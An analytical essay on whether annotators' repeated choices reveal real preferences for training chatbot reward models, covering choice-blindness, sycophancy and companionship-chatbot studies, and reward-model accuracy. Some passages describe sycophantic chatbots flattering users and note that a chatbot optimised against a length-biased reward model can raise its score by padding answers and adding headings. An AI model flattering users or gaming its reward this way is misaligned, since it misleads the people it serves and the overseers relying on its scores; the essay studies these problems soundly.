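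Ariely and colleagues make a similar point about transitivity, the economist's test of whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who remembers every earlier choice and wants to be consistent will always pass, even if the earliest choices were arbitrary.

Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that choosing may also change how much people like the options, so that they repeat the choice without remembering it. In the classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

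In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman values two chatbot answers at 7 and 5 out of 10, but random error leads her to rate both 6. She will probably choose the one she values at 7. When she rates them again with new random errors, her ratings will average 7 and 5. The chosen answer seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, but her choice only reflected a difference that the first ratings didn't show.

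Chen and Risen proposed having some people rate the options twice before choosing. A choice can't cause a change that came before it, so any gap that opens up between the two sets of ratings must come from the original preference. They found such a gap. Their objection is strongest for closely rated pairs, where choosing supposedly changes preferences most. So a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that repeated choices began as arbitrary ones.

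An experimenter can rule out a prior preference as the explanation for a repeated answer by making people believe they chose an option they had rejected. If they later favour that option, their original preference can't be the reason, because they preferred the other one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites experiments in which this kind of deception changed people's later choices between faces and how they intended to vote. A person might therefore repeatedly choose an option they had first rejected.

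### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if their chosen answer was swapped for the one they had rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants didn't object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). This failure to notice is called choice blindness, and earlier researchers had found similar rates when they swapped photographs of faces.

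In one trial, a participant chose an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Wu had language models classify all 200 explanations, with some manual checking:

| Explanation | Trials |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 |
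| Matched the swapped answer | 42 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

The 42 explanations that matched the swapped answer are decent evidence that people can sincerely defend a choice without knowing why they made it, or even without realizing they didn't make it. Asking annotators for their reasons is therefore an unreliable way to check whether they already had a preference.

But the experiment doesn't show that participants had no prior preference. For 69 of the 111 undetected swaps with a specific explanation, the explanation still matched the answer the person had originally picked. These people had retained something about their original choice, even though they didn't report the swap. Participants also saw only one answer on the explanation page, so to notice the swap they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just picked. Some may have noticed and assumed it was a technical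 fault not worth mentioning. After the task, some participants described the swaps even though they had not objected to most of them at the time.

The 91% figure doesn't directly measure self-agreement either, because no participant repeated a comparison. The participant who defended the wrong description of Lucifer might have picked the Venus explanation every time if asked on ten different days. Wu lists retests as a subject for future work. The finding also doesn't mean 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong, since annotation platforms normally record what people click and don't secretly replace it.

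### Teaching people how to choose

Developers can also make choices more orderly by influencing how annotators choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, studied this with a simple driving game. The researchers taught all participants the same scoring rules: each move loses one point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes that might stop before the destination.

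People can judge a short route by the points collected along it or by how close its moves are to the best available. A route that detours for coins may collect many points even though its moves are far from the best. Algorithms that learn a reward function from people's comparisons of routes need an assumption about which standard people use, and the researchers tried to get people to use the assumed one.

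The researchers first displayed the relevant number beside each route. People's choices moved towards the standard whose number was shown, although nobody had told them to follow it. Training people to apply one of the standards also moved their choices towards it. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making had a smaller effect, and in the basic version of the game it was statistically significant only for the question about outcomes. The training and wording experiments had only about ten people in each group, so the sizes of these effects are quite uncertain.

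Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so different values can't easily explain the different choices. If annotators kept using the rule they had been trained to use for comparing routes, their answers would be consistent on a retest, and a reward model that assumed this rule would predict their choices better. Neither result would show that they had judged routes that way before the training.

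Teaching annotators a common method can still be useful. In most of the experiments, it helped the algorithm learn a reward function that produced better driving. In one exception, the researchers trained people to count the points along each route. Their choices fitted the assumed standard better, but the algorithm learned less from them. The researchers could tell because they had written the scoring rules. A developer who trains annotators to compare chatbot answers has no such rules to check against, and could easily mistake better agreement with the training for a better measurement of what people want.

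### Keeping a preference that began with a question

A preference someone forms while answering may still be their own. Most people have no view on a novel, a food or a way of receiving criticism until they have to choose. Suppose a woman compares a blunt critique with a gentle one for the first time, thinks about which would help her more, and keeps choosing the blunt one for a year. It would be odd to dismiss her preference because it began with a researcher's question.

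Repetition can support a weaker version of the premise in her case. She may not have had the preference before the first session, but by the later sessions she has one that existed before the researcher asked again. This may be all that matters for a reward model that will guide a chatbot's future answers. Even her first choices contain some information, since Ghafouri and colleagues say that a constructed preference partly reflects which considerations a person gives weight to.

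The defence is weaker if a different starting point would have given her the opposite preference and she would have held it just as firmly. A developer who picks the first question would then be partly picking the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect constructed preferences not to carry over neatly to new contexts, which would be a practical problem. The woman might stand by her choice between two critiques of her own novel without having any view on how a chatbot should criticise a grieving friend's poem, yet a reward model would score answers in both cases.

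How she reacts to learning where the preference came from also matters. A student who discovers that his social security number influenced how much he offered for a keyboard has a reason to reconsider his offer. If the woman learns that she first chose the blunt critique because it appeared on the left, she could reply that a year of blunt critiques has improved her writing. Her preference would then rest on a reason unrelated to the layout of the page.

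## Stable choices that do not express values

A person can hold a preference for years that no researcher prompted and still wish they didn't have it. The third premise is that the preferences behind repeated choices express the person's values. Whether this is true depends partly on what makes a preference a value, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

### Three people and three accounts of value

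In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who takes the drug whenever he can but hates his addiction and wants to be rid of the craving.

The political theorist Jon Elster wrote in 1983 about people who adapt to deprivation, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. For example, a woman who grew up where women couldn't take paid work might have longed for a job as a girl, given up the wish because it made her miserable, and now always say she would rather stay at home.

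The third person shows a chatbot his business plans and always picks the answer that praises them most. Like the other two, he makes the same choice on different days and in different moods.

According to the theory of revealed preference, which economists associate with Paul Samuelson, people's choices show what they prefer. If valuing something means no more than preferring it in this sense, the third premise is true by definition, and the addict values his drug. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the theory "an often acceptable approximation" but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

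Frankfurt argued that people also have desires about their desires. In his example, an addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him, so the desire isn't fully his own. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* makes a similar point about himself. He expects that his behaviour in many environments would consistently suggest that he wants comfort and the esteem of others, but he identifies with the life goals he has reached by reflection.

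Frankfurt's account fits the addict well, but the woman is a harder case. She endorses her wish to stay at home, perhaps because endorsing it hurts less than resenting it. Endorsement can also be superficial, just as a choice can. The man with the business plans may say he wants honest criticism only because he would be embarrassed to say anything else.

Other philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, tie what is good for a person to what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Information may not remove the addict's craving, so Railton asks what an informed version of him would want the actual him to want. For the woman, the answer depends largely on whether being informed includes knowing what it is like to have a job.

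This account has difficulties too. Somebody has to decide which facts matter, and what people conclude may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, as another participant in the same discussion suggests. The accounts give these verdicts:

| Case | Chooses it? | Endorses wanting it? | Would want it if informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addict and the drug | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Woman and staying at home | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
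| Man and praise | Yes | Depends on the man | Depends on what the praise costs him |

The three accounts agree in many ordinary comparisons. Someone who repeatedly picks a correct explanation of why the sky is blue over a muddled one would probably stand by that choice, and more information would only strengthen it. The third premise is fairly safe in such cases. It is weakest when a person is drawn to an option for a reason they might disown, and their choices alone don't show which comparisons are like that.

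### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Perhaps enough data about the man's behaviour would show whether he really values praise. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it wouldn't, however much data there was. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person cares about, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π (called a policy). Any pair that satisfies

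p(R) = π

fits what the observer sees. At least four pairs fit the man's choices:

| What he cares about | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Praise | Picks the answer he values most |
| Avoiding praise | Picks the answer he values least |
| Nothing | Picks praise regardless of what he cares about |
| Accurate criticism | Tries to pick it but can't resist praise |

The second pair reverses both the planner and the reward of the first. If a rational planner with reward R picks praise, an anti-rational planner with reward −R does too, because the two reversals cancel. The third pair proves that every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and just output that behaviour.

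Seeing the man repeat his choice doesn't help distinguish the four pairs, because they all predict that he will pick praise every time. Someone who initially thinks the fourth pair is three times as likely as the first should still think so after a thousand identical choices. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and so has nothing left to learn from watching.

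Observing choices in new situations can settle some questions. If the flattering answers have always been longer, for example, a short flattering answer will show whether a person is choosing by length. But new situations can't distinguish a reward function and planner from the same pair with both reversed, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere.

Knowing exactly how an agent works may not be enough to determine what it values either. The essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is to press a button called B(0) until an outsider presses a button called X, then press B(1) until the outsider presses X again, and so on. One could say that the agent always wants to press B(0) and X sometimes interferes, or that X changes what it wants. A low mood that reliably switches someone from blunt answers to gentle ones could be described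 in the same two ways.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that this doesn't pick out the right pair, in four steps:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour and takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
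2. A few lines of code can turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Such pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. So if the right pair is simple, its opposite is about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair must specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. It would have to state, for instance, how far an arbitrary number shifts what someone will pay for wine, and how far for chocolate. This requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain, so the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

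The first three steps assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that makes any chosen pair very short. The fourth step is the most debatable, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out in support that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and within one person.

A strict preference for simplicity might still slightly favour the true pair of reward function and planner over the absurd pairs. If brains contain something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have to include both, and the absurd pairs would then need a little more code than the true one. But it isn't clear that anything in the brain matches what people mean by a value or a mistake.

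If the argument is right, the consequences could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without any assumptions about the reward function, whatever an AI system does will incur at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function.

### Assumptions about human error

People assume that others are at least roughly rational, so nobody seriously believes that the man hates praise and always picks what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They suggest that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. They hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

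We can easily rule out the absurd pairs, those with the anti-rational or the indifferent planner, by assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards. That still leaves the pair in which the man values praise and the pair in which he values criticism but can't resist praise. To choose between these two for a reward model, we need to know what kinds of mistake people make.

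The usual assumption, as in the Bradley-Terry model, is that people's errors are random, so a repeated mistake looks like a strong preference. If the man gives in to flattery and picks the flattering answer 75 times out of 100, the formula gives that answer a lead of 1.1 points. The lead rises to 2.9 points if he picks it 95 times, and to 4.6 if he picks it 99 times.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that assumes a more specific error, such as undervaluing the future, and infers the size of the error together with the person's preferences. For example, the man might ask on Sunday for blunt comments during the week, then pick praise whenever the comments arrive. If we assume people are often impatient but plan sensibly, these choices suggest that he values bluntness and is easily tempted. A hundred more weekday choices wouldn't suggest that, because he would make them all under the same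 temptation.

Evidence other than choices also depends on assumptions. A proposal in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* amounts to assuming that people could be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Rohin Shah, the post's author, considers this better than most assumptions but gives a possible counterexample. People say they want freedom from manipulation, yet some might be better off if they let an AI system argue with them about what they care about. The proposer also doubts that he is right about how he wants his own life to go.

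### Misreading the criterion in the same way every time

People can make consistent errors even when nothing tempts them. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes every retest, but other annotators may take the word to mean "emotionally supportive" or "easy to act on". Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

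To see what a consistency filter does with such an annotator, suppose she judges 100 pairs of answers. In 80 of them, the more informative answer is also the more helpful one in the designers' sense. In the other 20, it isn't. A second annotator understands the criterion but makes random errors 20% of the time:

| Annotator | Matches the intended criterion | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads "helpful" consistently | 80% | 100% |
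| Understands it but makes random errors | 80% | 68% |

A developer who keeps only the more consistent annotator will keep the one who misreads the question. If both annotators judged each pair several times, the other annotator's errors would mostly cancel out, but the consistent annotator's 20 errors would remain.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other ways to detect the problem. Differential item functioning analysis, a method from educational and psychological testing, checks whether groups that are alike overall on the quality being measured answer a particular question differently. Annotators who value information might agree with other annotators on most prompts but differ on prompts from grieving users, where comfort and information conflict. The analysis requires several items for each criterion and a record of each annotator's answers. A researcher with only one annotator can instead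 ask her to explain what "helpful" means and how she applied it.

Despite the misreading, her choices may reflect her values, since she may care a great deal about being well informed. But she would probably not endorse using her answers as evidence about which response is more supportive, because nobody told her that this was the question. Ghafouri and colleagues say that personalised models may be appropriate when annotators value different things, but that the developer should fix the question when annotators interpret the criterion differently.

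### Regular impulses

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, mathematically model choices that are regular but conflict with what people want on reflection. They compare an online platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude the guest wants more chips, though the guest may be hoping someone will move the bowl.

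Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform. After each item, such as a post or video, the impulsive self keeps the user there with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. It remains interested after each item with probability q. Items are worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and each one takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then

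average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those seen after wanting to stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Average length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
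| More lasting interest | 0.89 | 0 | 9 items | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 items | 1 |
| Even harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 items | 0 |

In the second and third rows, users view an average of nine items per session, but they get nine times as much value in one row as in the other. Observing more sessions would only confirm the average. In the last row, a visit would have negative value, so the reflective self stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users of a platform sometimes quit abruptly.

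Impulsive appeal isn't always bad in the model. Suppose content that is harder to stop viewing is also better, so that v = 2 + p. Value to the user then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases from 0 to 0.55, and falls to 0 only when p reaches about 0.90. A platform would therefore make its users worse off if it removed everything with impulsive appeal or if it maximised the length of their visits.

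Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, and the model can't show that it is true. It may be wrong for someone who plans an evening of educational documentaries, watches comedy instead and is glad of it. If the assumption holds, the model shows that a perfectly regular choice can be a poor guide to what the person values, even when the platform wants only to make its users happy.

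### A month with a friendlier chatbot

People's ratings of chatbots suggest that immediate appeal can overstate lasting approval. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity, and randomly assigned each person to one. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have had experiences, and expressed emotions and an interest in building a bond, while the least relationship-seeking were cold and formal.

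After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used in AI training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

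If the lead shrank steadily, it would still have been about 9 points after a week, so a retest then would have made the early ratings look fairly stable. However, the relationship-seeking versions were still ahead at the end, so a developer who used the first day's ratings would have overestimated how much more engaging people found them but still ranked the two kinds of chatbot correctly on average. People also rated both kinds as about equally helpful throughout the month, so a developer who asked about helpfulness would have found no reason to prefer either.

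Some participants may have come to mildly resemble the unwilling addict. Relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of people could fall into this group if both trends were random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it showed that relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. However, the researchers didn't measure whether people wished they didn't want the chatbot, which is different from wanting it more than they liked it.

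### People who prefer a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the case of the man who always picks praise. They had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o in random order. The sycophantic version affirmed the person's views, the neutral one took no side, and the challenging one pointed out flaws in their reasoning. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the about 33% expected from random choice.

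People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. This suggests that many people chose the sycophantic version because it made them feel understood, not necessarily because they mistook flattery for good advice. A person can value feeling understood, and nobody asked the participants whether they would rather not have been swayed by that feeling.

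Earlier in the research, 228 other people rated how important different kinds of support would be when they wanted advice. They considered understanding and care much more important from someone close to them than from an AI system. The sycophantic version may appeal to a desire that people don't think a chatbot should satisfy, or people may have underestimated how much they would like getting this support from one.

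The three-week trial gives some idea of the costs. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to a control group without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week about personal topics, chosen so that uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version had these effects:

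- People's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.
- Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70.
- There was no detectable difference in time spent with others, in how well people felt other humans understood them, or in intellectual humility.

Both detected effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so that result needs replication. The neutral version may also be an unusual comparison, because the researchers added a second step to remove affirming language that the chatbot would normally have produced.

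Throughout the three weeks, people rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood by it. But in the study by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, whichever version they used. The studies used different models, topics and questions, so it's hard to say why their results differed. Still, a developer can't assume that the appeal of every flattering answer will wear off after a few weeks of use. In a five-day trial with 992 people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated use affected perceptions of a chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness more than personalisation did.

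Neither of the longer trials tested whether people who repeatedly chose flattery would later stand by that choice. The trials make it plausible that a stable preference for flattery can have downsides that people don't notice when they choose, but they don't show how many people would change their minds if they knew.

### The case for following people's choices

A developer who decides that people's repeated choices don't express their real values has to use some other standard, which risks paternalism. The man with the business plans may hear criticism from his bank, his accountant and his brother all week, and come to the chatbot for the encouragement he needs to carry on. The developer sees only that he picks praise. The man usually knows more about his own life than the developer does, and he has to live with the result.

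A developer's mistakes also affect more people than a user's. If the man is wrong about what he needs, he can choose differently tomorrow. If a developer wrongly decides that nobody should get much encouragement, the decision affects every user of the chatbot, and most will never know that anyone made it. Developers also have their own tastes and commercial interests, and can easily justify acting on them by claiming to give users what they would want if they were better informed.

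Following people's choices assumes that those choices are good guides to what they want, so it isn't a neutral policy. But it at least lets each person decide for themselves, which is a reason to follow repeated choices by default and depart from them only with specific evidence.

The three accounts of value allow different departures from a person's choices. If the addict asks his friends to hide the drug, they can refuse to hand it over without replacing his judgment with theirs. A chatbot that gives the man blunt comments because he asked for them in advance is similar, although designers still have to decide when he can cancel the request. Overriding someone on the grounds that they would agree if informed is riskier, because they haven't agreed and may never do so.

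The woman who has adapted to having no job is the hardest case. Telling her that she doesn't know what she wants would be insulting. Yet if an assistant learns from her choices never to mention paid work, she will get less because she has learned to ask for less. The assistant could still show her a suitable job from time to time, which would let her change her mind without assuming that she should.

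Ibrahim and colleagues go further in the case of sycophancy, arguing that offering users a choice of chatbot styles probably won't be enough and that preventing the harm will depend mainly on changing the models. Their results partly support this, but the argument also depends on judging that a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction, along with any longer-term harm, matters more than giving people the chatbot most of them chose.

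## What agreement with choices shows about the model

A developer who wants to follow people's choices needs a reward model that has learned the preferences behind them. The fourth premise is that a model that predicts someone's repeated choices has learned the preference that produced them. Developers usually check this by measuring accuracy on held-out choices. But accuracy is hard to interpret, because people's own answers vary and a model can be accurate while relying on the wrong features of the options.

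### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a woman compares the same two chatbot answers many times and picks her usual favourite with probability m, which is at least one half. A model can't do better than to predict the favourite every time, so its accuracy on this pair can't exceed m. Her self-agreement, a, is the chance that she picks the favourite on two occasions or the other answer on both:

a = m² + (1 − m)².

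If m is 0.8, a is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The model can therefore agree with her more often (80%) than she agrees with herself (68%), because either of her two answers can depart from her usual choice, while the model always predicts that choice. The ratio of accuracy to self-agreement, which some researchers report for digital twins, can therefore exceed 1, and in this example it could reach 1.18.

Solving the equation for m gives the ceiling for a pair with known self-agreement:

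m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Researchers normally know only the average self-agreement over many pairs, but the ceiling also depends on how the inconsistency is spread across those pairs. Suppose two people each have 68% self-agreement. One picks her favourite 80% of the time on every pair, so the ceiling is 80%. The other always gives the same answer on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the remaining 64%. A model can get all of the 36% right but only half of the 64%, so the ceiling is 68%.

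These two cases are the extremes. On any single pair,

m − a = (2m − 1)(1 − m),

which is never negative, so the ceiling is never below self-agreement. The two are equal only if every pair is either a coin flip or a certainty. At the other end, the curve of m against a bends downwards, so for a given average self-agreement the ceiling is highest when m is the same for every pair. Over a mixture of questions, then,

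a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The derivation assumes that the repeated answers are independent and that the person's preferences don't change between sessions. If she remembers her earlier answers and repeats them, her self-agreement rises and the estimated ceiling is too high. If her preferences change between sessions, the estimate is too low, because a model might still predict her choices perfectly within each session.

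The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. The formula gives a ceiling of at most 65% for the novelist whose preference reversed in low moods, but a model with his mood as an input could exceed it.

### A reward model level with its users

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same language model wrote both answers to each question, one with access to nine entries from the person's history and profile and one without. The reward model compares the two answers on twelve features, such as the number of headings and whether the assumptions about the user are justified, and learns how much weight to give each.

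On the retest, people repeated their first choice for 68.0% of all pairs, which puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 68% and 80%. For pairs on which they had first called one answer "much better", they repeated their choice 73.9% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%. The model's accuracy on 291 such pairs was 72.8%.

The paper correctly describes this accuracy as approaching people's own consistency, but 73.9% is the lowest ceiling on accuracy that the formula's assumptions allow. If people's inconsistency were spread evenly over the pairs, a perfect predictor would be right about 12 percentage points more often than this model.

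Even the range of 74–85% is more precise than the data allow. With only 46 repeats, the true self-agreement could easily be from 60% to 84%, which would put the ceiling between 60% and 91%. All the repeats also came from just ten people, who may not resemble the other 77.

The formula assumes two possible answers, but the study's participants could also say that the two responses were about the same. Someone who moved from "much better" to "about the same" seems to count as inconsistent, although they might have picked the same response again if forced to choose. The researchers also sorted the pairs by how strongly people had answered the first time, and some of the strong answers were probably overstatements that people softened or reversed on the retest. Both problems can make people look less predictable than they are, so the real ceiling could be above 85%.

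The best possible accuracy for this model could also be lower than people's self-agreement, because the researchers tested it on people whose choices it had never seen. Suppose again that 73 people always pick A and 27 always pick B. Their self-agreement is 100%, but a model that can't tell the two groups apart can't get more than 73% right. The memory-aware model receives some information about each person, but none of their previous choices. Its 72.8% accuracy may therefore be close to the best possible with that information, or well short of it. The model clearly learned something, since always predicting the answer written without memories would have been right only 55.0% of the time.

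A lower ceiling would also help explain why the kidney study found people with unstable choices harder to predict, because any model would have made some of the extra errors.

### Testing only on consistent pairs

The researchers left out slight preferences because people repeated them less often. Excluding them reduces noise but also makes the test easier, so the accuracy doesn't apply to comparisons in general.

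The effect is largest when a developer tests only on pairs where the person gave the same answer twice. Suppose someone picks their favourite answer 80% of the time on every pair. A model that always predicts the favourite is then 80% accurate. The person picks the favourite twice in 64% of pairs and the other answer twice in 4%, so on the consistent pairs the same model is right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

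A poor model can also score well on this kind of test. Take the man who picked the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs in each of two sessions. His choices matched in 74 pairs, and in 67 of those he picked the longer answer both times. A model that always predicts the longer answer is right on 80% of all the pairs and 91% of the consistent ones, although it has learned only that he tends to pick longer answers. Even the 80% looks impressive, because his self-agreement of 74% implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%. Accuracy near the ceiling therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more than a simple cue.

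Selecting pairs by the model's confidence has a similar effect. The memory-aware model's accuracy rose to 83.7% on the half of the pairs where it was most confident, and to 88.8% on the top quarter. This is useful to a developer who can ignore the model's uncertain predictions. But these figures are not comparable with the 73.9% self-agreement rate, because people might well repeat their choices more often on the same easy pairs.

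### Correct predictions for the wrong reasons

The two largest weights in the memory-aware model were for headings and length. When one answer's lead in headings grows by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same, the odds that people prefer it rise by a factor of about 1.9. For relative length, the factor is about 1.8. The researchers acknowledge that length is hard to separate from quality, since a thorough answer usually needs more words.

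As with the woman who chose long, reassuring answers, a reward model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether people liked the length or what came with it. This matters once a developer trains a chatbot to raise the score the model gives it, because the chatbot can do that just by padding its answers and adding headings.

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the outcome it should track. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A system trained on the game can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin, and its behaviour won't reveal the mistake until somebody moves the coin.

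Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made an early systematic study of the problem in models trained on preferences. They found that it could get worse when irrelevant features varied along with the relevant ones, when people's stated preferences contained random errors, or when information about the situation was missing. When they optimised behaviour for a mistaken reward function, the behaviour moved away from the training examples and then scored highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one.

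More consistent choices should help with random errors, but not with an irrelevant feature that always accompanies the preferred option, because each repeat contains the same ambiguity.

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check whether the reasons make sense. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathises and offers advice in bullet points. The other describes the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan.

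Lai and colleagues measured how often reward models reached correct verdicts for reasons that missed the point of a reference explanation. Two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences, at 74.1% and 74.7%. The reasons missed the point in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same smaller language model. Reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model's performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

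The collapse is good evidence that two equally accurate reward models can have very different effects. It is weaker evidence that unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the two models differ in other ways, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The figures for unsound reasons also depend on another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the reasons against them.

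Training for accuracy alone may make a model's reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to match people's verdicts, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share did not rise on the same benchmark for a smaller model trained in the same way.

### Accuracy with corrupted labels

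Besides the experiment in which annotators failed to notice swapped choices, Wu tested what happens to a reward model when some of its training labels are wrong. The training data contained 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of them, trained reward models on the result, and tested all the models on the same unaltered pairs. The smaller model had 86 million parameters and the larger one 2 billion. The smaller one gave these results:

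| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that differed from the uncorrupted model's | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

With 30% of the labels swapped, accuracy was still above 61%. But the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, while the larger model's margin halved at about 33%.

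A reward model's margin between two answers can shrink while the model still ranks them as people do. Suppose people pick answer A over B 95% of the time, and someone then swaps 30% of the labels. The records will favour A in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of cases. A model that fits these records perfectly will still score A higher, but by about 0.75 points instead of 2.9. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model used to select answers only needs to put them in the right order, and by that standard much of the fall in the margin is harmless.

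The reversed verdicts are more worrying. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on about 20% of the test pairs. The figures imply that roughly 12% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. The model's scores also became more closely related to answer length. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, yet the model tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The ordinary correlation in the table was low because the scores had become so close together.

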